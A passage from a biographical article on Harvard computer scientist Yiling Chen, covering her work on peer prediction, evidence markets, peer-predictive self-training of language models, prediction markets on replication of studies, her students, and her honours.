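multiplied by a constant that sets the size of the payments. With a constant of 100, someone who moves the forecast from 0.50 to 0.70 gains $16.70 if the last report is 0.80 and loses $17.19 if it is 0.40. If everyone just repeats the same forecast, the formula pays nothing, so the empty equilibrium is no longer attractive.

The last few people receive a flat fee instead, because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster. Suppose the forecast is 0.50 and Ann has a weak clue that justifies 0.60. An honest report earns her $2.01 on average. Now suppose she reports 0.90, as if she had a strong clue, and the last person believes her. If that person has only one other clue, which is right 80% of the time, Ann expects to earn $25.71. If the person has four such clues, they mostly outweigh her lie, and she expects to lose $5.19.

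Srinivasan and colleagues proved that this works in general. If enough people report between each scored person and the end, honesty is an equilibrium in which any lie costs the liar money. The theorem assumes that everyone is rational and indifferent to risk and starts from the same known probabilities. It also assumes that, once the truth is fixed, one person's clue carries no information about another's, as with the product breakages in Chen's work on bluffing. Empty equilibria still exist, and so does one in which everyone swaps "yes" and "no".

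*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, describes this design as closer to peer prediction than to a traditional market. The review expresses scepticism about a simpler alternative, an ordinary prediction market settled at its own final price, which it calls a bubble with no underlying value. The theorem supporting the design by Srinivasan and colleagues covers only people who meet its assumptions and expect others to be honest. *Trick or Treat* shows that real people may not meet these conditions. Srinivasan and colleagues called experiments the most important next step.

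Chen's group used a related idea for forecasting contests, where outcomes do become known but are noisy. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a good forecaster who said 6% looks wrong. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore score each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, chosen to fit the outcomes of the other questions. They proved that honesty can be an equilibrium when a contest scores people against the true probabilities, but they did not prove that it is one under WOMAC. On real forecasting data, WOMAC scores predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary contest scores did.

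### Paying for evidence

A self-resolving market reveals what people believe but not why. In *Evidence Markets* (June 2026), Hossain, Andrade and colleagues proposed a market that also pays for evidence and can use that evidence to settle the question. Their main example is a market on which language model is better at a given task, where the evidence is test questions with answers.

The market is an LMSR in which b, the number that sets its depth, falls as good evidence accumulates. A trader who changes the probability of the eventual winner from p to q, and whose evidence lowers b from b₁ to b₂, receives b₂ ln q − b₁ ln p. If the forecast is 0.50 and a trader's evidence lowers b from 100 to 90, the trader receives $6.93 whichever model wins, even without changing the forecast. At a forecast of 0.95, the same evidence would earn only $1.99 on average, so the market pays most for evidence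 when the forecast is closest to 0.50. The operator never loses more than it could in an ordinary LMSR with the same starting value of b.

If no outside event will settle the question, the market closes after K pieces of evidence. It then draws a winner at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(θ/τ), where θ is the share of the evidence that supports a given answer and τ is a number the operator chooses. The randomness limits what a trader can gain by hiding unfavourable evidence. Suppose one model answers 80% of the questions correctly and another 60%, and a trader holds 5 of the 100 questions:

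| τ | Chance that the better model wins | Most that hiding evidence can shift this chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 25 percentage points |
| 1 | 55% | 2.5 percentage points |

Hossain and colleagues proved that with a large enough τ, nobody can gain more than a chosen small amount by withholding evidence or misreporting their belief. As the table shows, a large τ can also make the result nearly random. They respond that the operator can ignore the draw and compare the models directly on the collected questions. When an outside event settles the market, full honesty is strictly best.

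The theorems cover traders who hide evidence but not those who invent it. The researchers rejected peer prediction as a way to check submissions because the checkers may also be traders. Someone who has already bet would approve only evidence that supports the bet. Someone who plans to bet later would approve none, because new evidence lowers b and with it their possible profit. Paying checkers enough to outweigh these motives could be very expensive.

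They propose a language model as the judge instead. Anyone who disputes a ruling must put up money, which they lose if the judge upholds it. The researchers acknowledge that the judge is a central point of failure.

### Language models that learn from each other

Peer prediction is also now used to train AI models when correct answers aren't available. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), at the University of California, Berkeley, use it to evaluate and train language models, rewarding honest and informative answers over deceptive ones. Chen's group published its own method in April 2026, in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Using it, three small models with one to two billion parameters each, Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved together on mathematics problems.

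The models answer each problem in turn, and each sees the answers before its own. The last answer serves as the reference. For every earlier model, the program computes

r = ln(probability of the last answer, given the problem and the model's own answer) − ln(probability of the last answer, given the problem alone),

using that model's own probabilities. A high r means that the model's answer pointed towards the last one. The program then trains the model on its own answer with weight 1/(1 + e^(r/3)). The weight is 0.5 when r is 0, 0.12 when r is 6 and 0.88 when r is −6. The last model trains on its answer with full weight, and the order changes after each pass through the problems.

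The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three models.

| Benchmark | Before | Peer-predictive training | Training on own answers | Training on majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq | 15.58 | 18.58 | 15.33 | 15.64 |
| MATH-500-Numeric | 25.98 | 28.13 | 26.60 | 26.20 |
| MultiArith | 64.45 | 68.78 | 64.69 | 65.63 |

The average gains were 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, and both simpler methods did worse on every benchmark. Individual models gained between 0.9 and 7.7 points. Some differences were smaller than the variation between runs. On MultiArith, for example, Gemma scored 57.5% with the new method and 57.3% after training on its own answers, and each score varied by about 3 points. Larger models, with three to eight billion parameters, also improved.

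Feng and colleagues also found that supervised training and reinforcement learning on 500 problems from another collection gave smaller or less consistent gains than the new method. The comparison favours the new method because that method trained on the test problems, though without their answers. The researchers left performance on unseen problems to future work. The new method's gains levelled off over five passes through the data.

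It is less clear why the method works. According to the paper, a model whose answer fits poorly with the group's gets a larger correction. But the formula trains the model on its own answer, so a larger weight makes it more likely to repeat that answer. Models may instead move towards the group's answer because they take turns answering last. Removing the weights while keeping the sequence of answers would settle the matter, but none of the comparisons does this. The paper's convergence theorem doesn't settle it either, because it assumes that a model improves whenever the group's signal is better than the model.

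## Students, collaborators, conference roles and honours at Harvard

Harvard hired Chen as an assistant professor of computer science in 2008, promoted her to associate professor in 2012 and named her John L. Loeb Associate Professor of Natural Sciences in 2013. She became a full professor with tenure in 2015, a promotion Harvard's engineering school announced on 20 July. She is also a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society.

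Chen belongs to the Harvard EconCS Group, which works on problems shared by economics and computer science. Its other faculty members are David Parkes, Ariel Procaccia, Milind Tambe and the economist Yannai Gonczarowski. Chen has written with Parkes since 2009, on subjects including question-and-answer forums and software markets. They wrote *Truth, Justice, and Cake Cutting* (2010) with Procaccia and John Lai.

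The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists ten people who completed doctorates under Chen. The subjects in the table come from the papers they wrote with her, as listed in dblp.

| Student | Doctorate | Subject of papers with Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Ruberry | 2013 | Market makers and markets that guide decisions |
| Xi Alice Gao | 2014 | Strategic trading; experiments on peer prediction |
| Andrew (Qiushi) Mao | 2015 | Voting methods and online experiments |
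| Bo Waggoner | 2016 | How one piece of information affects the value of another |
| Ming Yin | 2017 | Pay and bonuses for online workers |
| Ben Green | 2020 | How people use algorithmic risk scores |
| Lily Hu | 2022 | Fairness in hiring and classification |
| Chara Podimata | 2022 | Learning from people who may game the system |
| Juntao Wang | 2022 | Scoring and combining forecasts without known outcomes |
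| Shuran Zheng | 2022 | Buying data and selling information |

The group's roster also lists Safwan Hossain, first author on *Evidence Markets*, and Tao Lin as her students. Yanchen (Jeff) Jiang names Parkes and Chen as joint advisers.

### Betting on whether studies replicate

A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether the result holds. Replications take time and money, and many published results fail to replicate, so it would help to know in advance which findings are doubtful. In 1995, Robin Hanson suggested that scientists could bet on such questions. From 2012, Chen worked on several tests of the idea with a group that included the economists Anna Dreber and Magnus Johannesson, of the Stockholm School of Economics, and Thomas Pfeiffer, of the New Zealand Institute for Advanced Study.

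The first test drew on the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, a large effort to repeat studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran prediction markets on 44 of these studies, 23 in November 2012 and 21 in October 2014, and reported the results in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015). Each set of markets stayed open for two weeks and was open to psychology researchers, from graduate students to professors; 47 traded in the first set and 45 in the second. Each trader received $100 to bet with, and nobody could bet on a replication they were helping to run. In all but one market, a share paid $1 if the replication found an effect in the same direction as the original, with a p-value below 0.05. According to the paper's list of contributions, Chen helped carry out the research, while others designed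 it and analysed the data.

The markets used the LMSR with b = 100, as in the earlier examples. A trader who put $10 into one study could move its price from 0.50 to about 0.55, and one who put in the whole $100 could move it to 0.82. The researchers could lose at most about $3,050 across all 44 markets, on top of the money they gave the traders.

Replication teams finished 41 of the studies in time, and 16 of those replicated. The final price was on the correct side of 0.50 for 29 of the 41, or 71%. Before trading began, participants also stated the probability that each study would replicate. The average was on the correct side for 23 of 40 studies (58%), and giving more weight to people who rated themselves as experts reduced this to 20 studies.

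Dreber and colleagues compared the market's 71% accuracy with the 50% expected from random guessing. Always predicting failure would have been right for 25 of the 41 studies, only four fewer than the market. But nobody knew beforehand that failures would be so common. The traders didn't expect it, since the average price was 0.55 and only 39% of the finished studies replicated.

The market also had a significantly lower absolute error than the survey. This measure favoured the most extreme forecasts in Chen's football study, and the market's forecasts were more extreme here too. Its prices ranged from 0.13 to 0.88, while the survey averages ranged from 0.32 to 0.74.

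A price estimates the chance that a replication will succeed, which is different from the chance that the hypothesis is true. Dreber and colleagues used Bayes' rule to get from one to the other. Suppose that the original study and the replication each have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. If x is the chance that the hypothesis is true, given the original result, then a price of 0.55 means that

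0.9x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.55,

so x is 59%. For one positive result to have raised the chance that far, the hypothesis must have started with a chance of only 7%. If the replication succeeds, the chance rises to 96%. If it fails, the chance falls to 13%.

Across the 44 studies, the median chance that the hypothesis was true was 8.8% before the original study and 56% after it. After the replications, it rose to 98% for the studies that replicated and fell to 6.3% for those that didn't. On these estimates, about 43% of the significant findings in the three journals were false positives.

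The low starting figure depends on the original studies having produced false positives no more often than their significance levels imply. Researchers who try several analyses and report the best one produce more false positives. If this practice had raised the original study's false-positive rate in the example from 5% to 30%, the same price would imply a starting chance of 32% instead of 7%.

Three later sets of markets covered experiments in economics, social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*, and new and classic effects in psychology. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled them with the first set. According to a summary in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* (Viganola, Buckles and colleagues, 2021), market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 76 of 104 findings (73%), and survey averages did so for 68 of 103 (66%). The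 correlation between price and outcome ranged from 0.30 for the economics experiments to 0.84 for the studies from *Nature* and *Science*.

Viganola and colleagues, including Chen, studied whether researchers could also predict the results of new experiments. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had a programme that used an online game called Boomtown to test theories of what motivates groups to innovate. In October and November 2019, 39 people, most of them academics, traded on 22 of the programme's hypotheses. The experimenters would count a hypothesis as supported if the effect went in the predicted direction and the data were at least ten times as likely under the hypothesis as under the alternative.

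Only six of the 22 hypotheses met that standard, but the average price was 0.58. Prices were on the correct side of 0.50 for 11 hypotheses, while predicting failure every time would have been right for 16. The mean squared error was 0.275, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every hypothesis. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.31, which isn't statistically significant, though a real relationship could easily go undetected with so few hypotheses. The correlation rose to 0.48 when the researchers used average prices from the second half of the trading period.

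They gave a plausible reason why this task was harder. People who bet on a replication can look at the original p-value, an important predictor of the outcome, but a new hypothesis has none. The sample was also small, and the unfamiliar statistical test may have confused traders, so the study can't show which of these mattered most.

### Using the market to choose

If prices can separate sound studies from doubtful ones, they can help decide which studies to repeat. A market used to guide a decision is called a decision market, and it has an incentive problem. Bets on a study that nobody repeats can't be settled, so traders would only bet on the studies they expect to be chosen. Chen had worked on such problems with Ian Kash, Ruberry and Victor Shnayder in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). One remedy is to give every study some chance of being chosen and pay more for bets on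 the unlikely ones, to make up for the bets that never settle.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, including Chen, tried this in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024). They took 41 experiments run on Mechanical Turk and published in *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018. The 162 traders, all social scientists, had $50 each. They knew that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest and 2 of the remaining 17, chosen at random. Because a study in the middle group had only a 2 in 17 chance of selection, the team multiplied the payoffs on it by 8.5 if it was chosen. On average, a bet on that study was therefore worth as much as if the team had been certain to repeat it.

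| Final price | Studies repeated | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Middle 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest 12 | 12 | 4 |

The replications had on average 3.5 times as many participants as the originals, but found effects less than half as large. The difference between the top and bottom groups has a p-value of 0.036. Holzmeister and colleagues called this suggestive evidence, because they had decided in advance to require 0.005 for significance. A difference this large would help a funder decide what to check first, but it wouldn't justify dismissing a study unchecked, since a third of the least trusted results held up.

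In 2019, DARPA's SCORE programme set out to forecast on a much larger scale, giving confidence scores to about 3,000 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes the plans of a team that included Chen. Other teams would replicate only about 250 of the papers, so most forecasts could never be checked against an outcome. The team planned to use prediction markets, a decision market to help choose papers for replication, and peer prediction to reward forecasts on papers that would not be replicated.

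Some results differed little between markets and surveys. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields*, a study of the programme's early forecasts, found a correlation of 0.935 between market prices and forecasts from a survey that used peer assessment. This correlation does not measure the accuracy of either method.

The main results came out in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reported that 151 of 274 claims replicated, or 55%. Counted by paper, the figure was 49% of 164, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The market team, led by Charles Twardy, predicted outcomes with 78% accuracy, and a separate team that had people discuss each claim in groups reached 76%. Both did much better than always making the same prediction,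 which would have been right about half the time. But each figure comes from the measure on which that method did best, so it probably somewhat overstates how well the method would do in practice. None of the three automated systems in the programme predicted replication consistently well.

Several of Chen's collaborators have since run markets on 28 more replications without her. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* that the markets have some predictive value but that running the replication is much more informative.

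### Risk scores and human decisions

Chen and Ben Green studied forecasts that are made by programs and used by people. Some US courts, for example, use algorithmic scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Much of the debate about these tools has concerned the scores themselves. According to Harvard Magazine's *Confronting pitfalls of machine learning, artificial intelligence*, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that one system meant to help judges with sentencing was biased against Black people.

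Green and Chen studied the people who use the scores, in what they called "algorithm-in-the-loop" decision making, where a program advises and a person decides. Their 2019 papers, *Disparate Interactions* and *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, examined fairness and the limits of the approach. In 2021 they reported that risk scores can alter how people make decisions in high-stakes government settings, an effect that testing a score's accuracy would miss. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2023), which Chen wrote with Gali Noti, a postdoctoral researcher in the EconCS group, examined when a program should offer advice.

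### Conference roles and honours

Chen has helped run conferences on prediction markets, crowdsourcing, and economics and computation, as well as one of the main general AI conferences. For most of them, dblp lists her only as an editor of the proceedings, a job that usually goes to the conference or programme chairs. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) names her and Jennifer Neville as program cochairs of its 2023 conference.

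| Year | Event | Chen's recorded role | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Second Workshop on Prediction Markets, at EC | Co-author of the workshop's entry in the proceedings | John Ledyard, David Pennock, Eric Zitzewitz |
| 2012 | Fourth Human Computation Workshop, Toronto | Co-editor | Panagiotis Ipeirotis, Edith Law, Luis von Ahn, Haoqi Zhang |
| 2013 | Web and Internet Economics (WINE), Cambridge, Massachusetts | Co-editor | Nicole Immorlica |
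| 2016 | EC, Maastricht | Co-editor | Vincent Conitzer, Dirk Bergemann |
| 2018 | HCOMP, Zürich | Co-editor | Gabriella Kazai |
| 2023 | AAAI, Washington, DC | Program cochair | Jennifer Neville |

The 2012 workshop was the last before HCOMP became a separate conference. Chen also introduced journal issues of selected papers from WINE 2013, with Immorlica, and from EC 2016, with Bergemann.

Her honours include the National Science Foundation's CAREER award, a grant for researchers early in their careers. It appears to be the $366,473 grant that Grantome, a database of research funding, lists for February 2010 to January 2015. The project aimed to make prediction markets harder to manipulate and to find combinatorial markets that computers can run efficiently. The grant also helped pay for the 2015 replication study.

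In 2011 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* named Chen one of "AI's 10 to Watch". A committee from the magazine's boards chooses the ten every two years from nominations by senior researchers, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Computer scientist Yiling Chen named among "AI's 10 to Watch"*. In March 2016 she received the Early Career Award of Penn State's Graduate School Alumni Society, which goes to graduates for achievements within ten years of their degree.

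### Public statements on AI

Chen discussed bias in AI in a 2019 *Harvard Magazine* article. She described people as "self-interested, independent, error-prone," and too unpredictable for any algorithm to guarantee fairness in every situation. This led her to ask how to remove bias from the data an algorithm learns from.

Her example was a hiring proposal she developed with Lily Hu. If members of a minority group expect discrimination, fewer of them may pay for a degree. Employers may then conclude that the group doesn't try hard, and an algorithm trained on past hires may repeat the pattern. Chen and Hu proposed that every candidate first spend two years in a temporary job market, something like an internship, where employers must hire from each group in representative numbers. After that, employers would hire on performance alone. Chen said the groups would eventually reach parity because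 they are equally talented overall. The proposal depends on that premise and on employers' willingness to join a scheme that covers the whole labour market.

In a 2024 paper, Chen, Parkes, Tambe and six others argued that researchers should further develop "social environment design", a framework for using AI to make policy. Her Berkman Klein profile describes her research as making AI systems more robust when people behave strategically, with attention to incentives and social impact. Neither the profile nor her remarks in *Harvard Magazine* include a position on catastrophic risks from AI.
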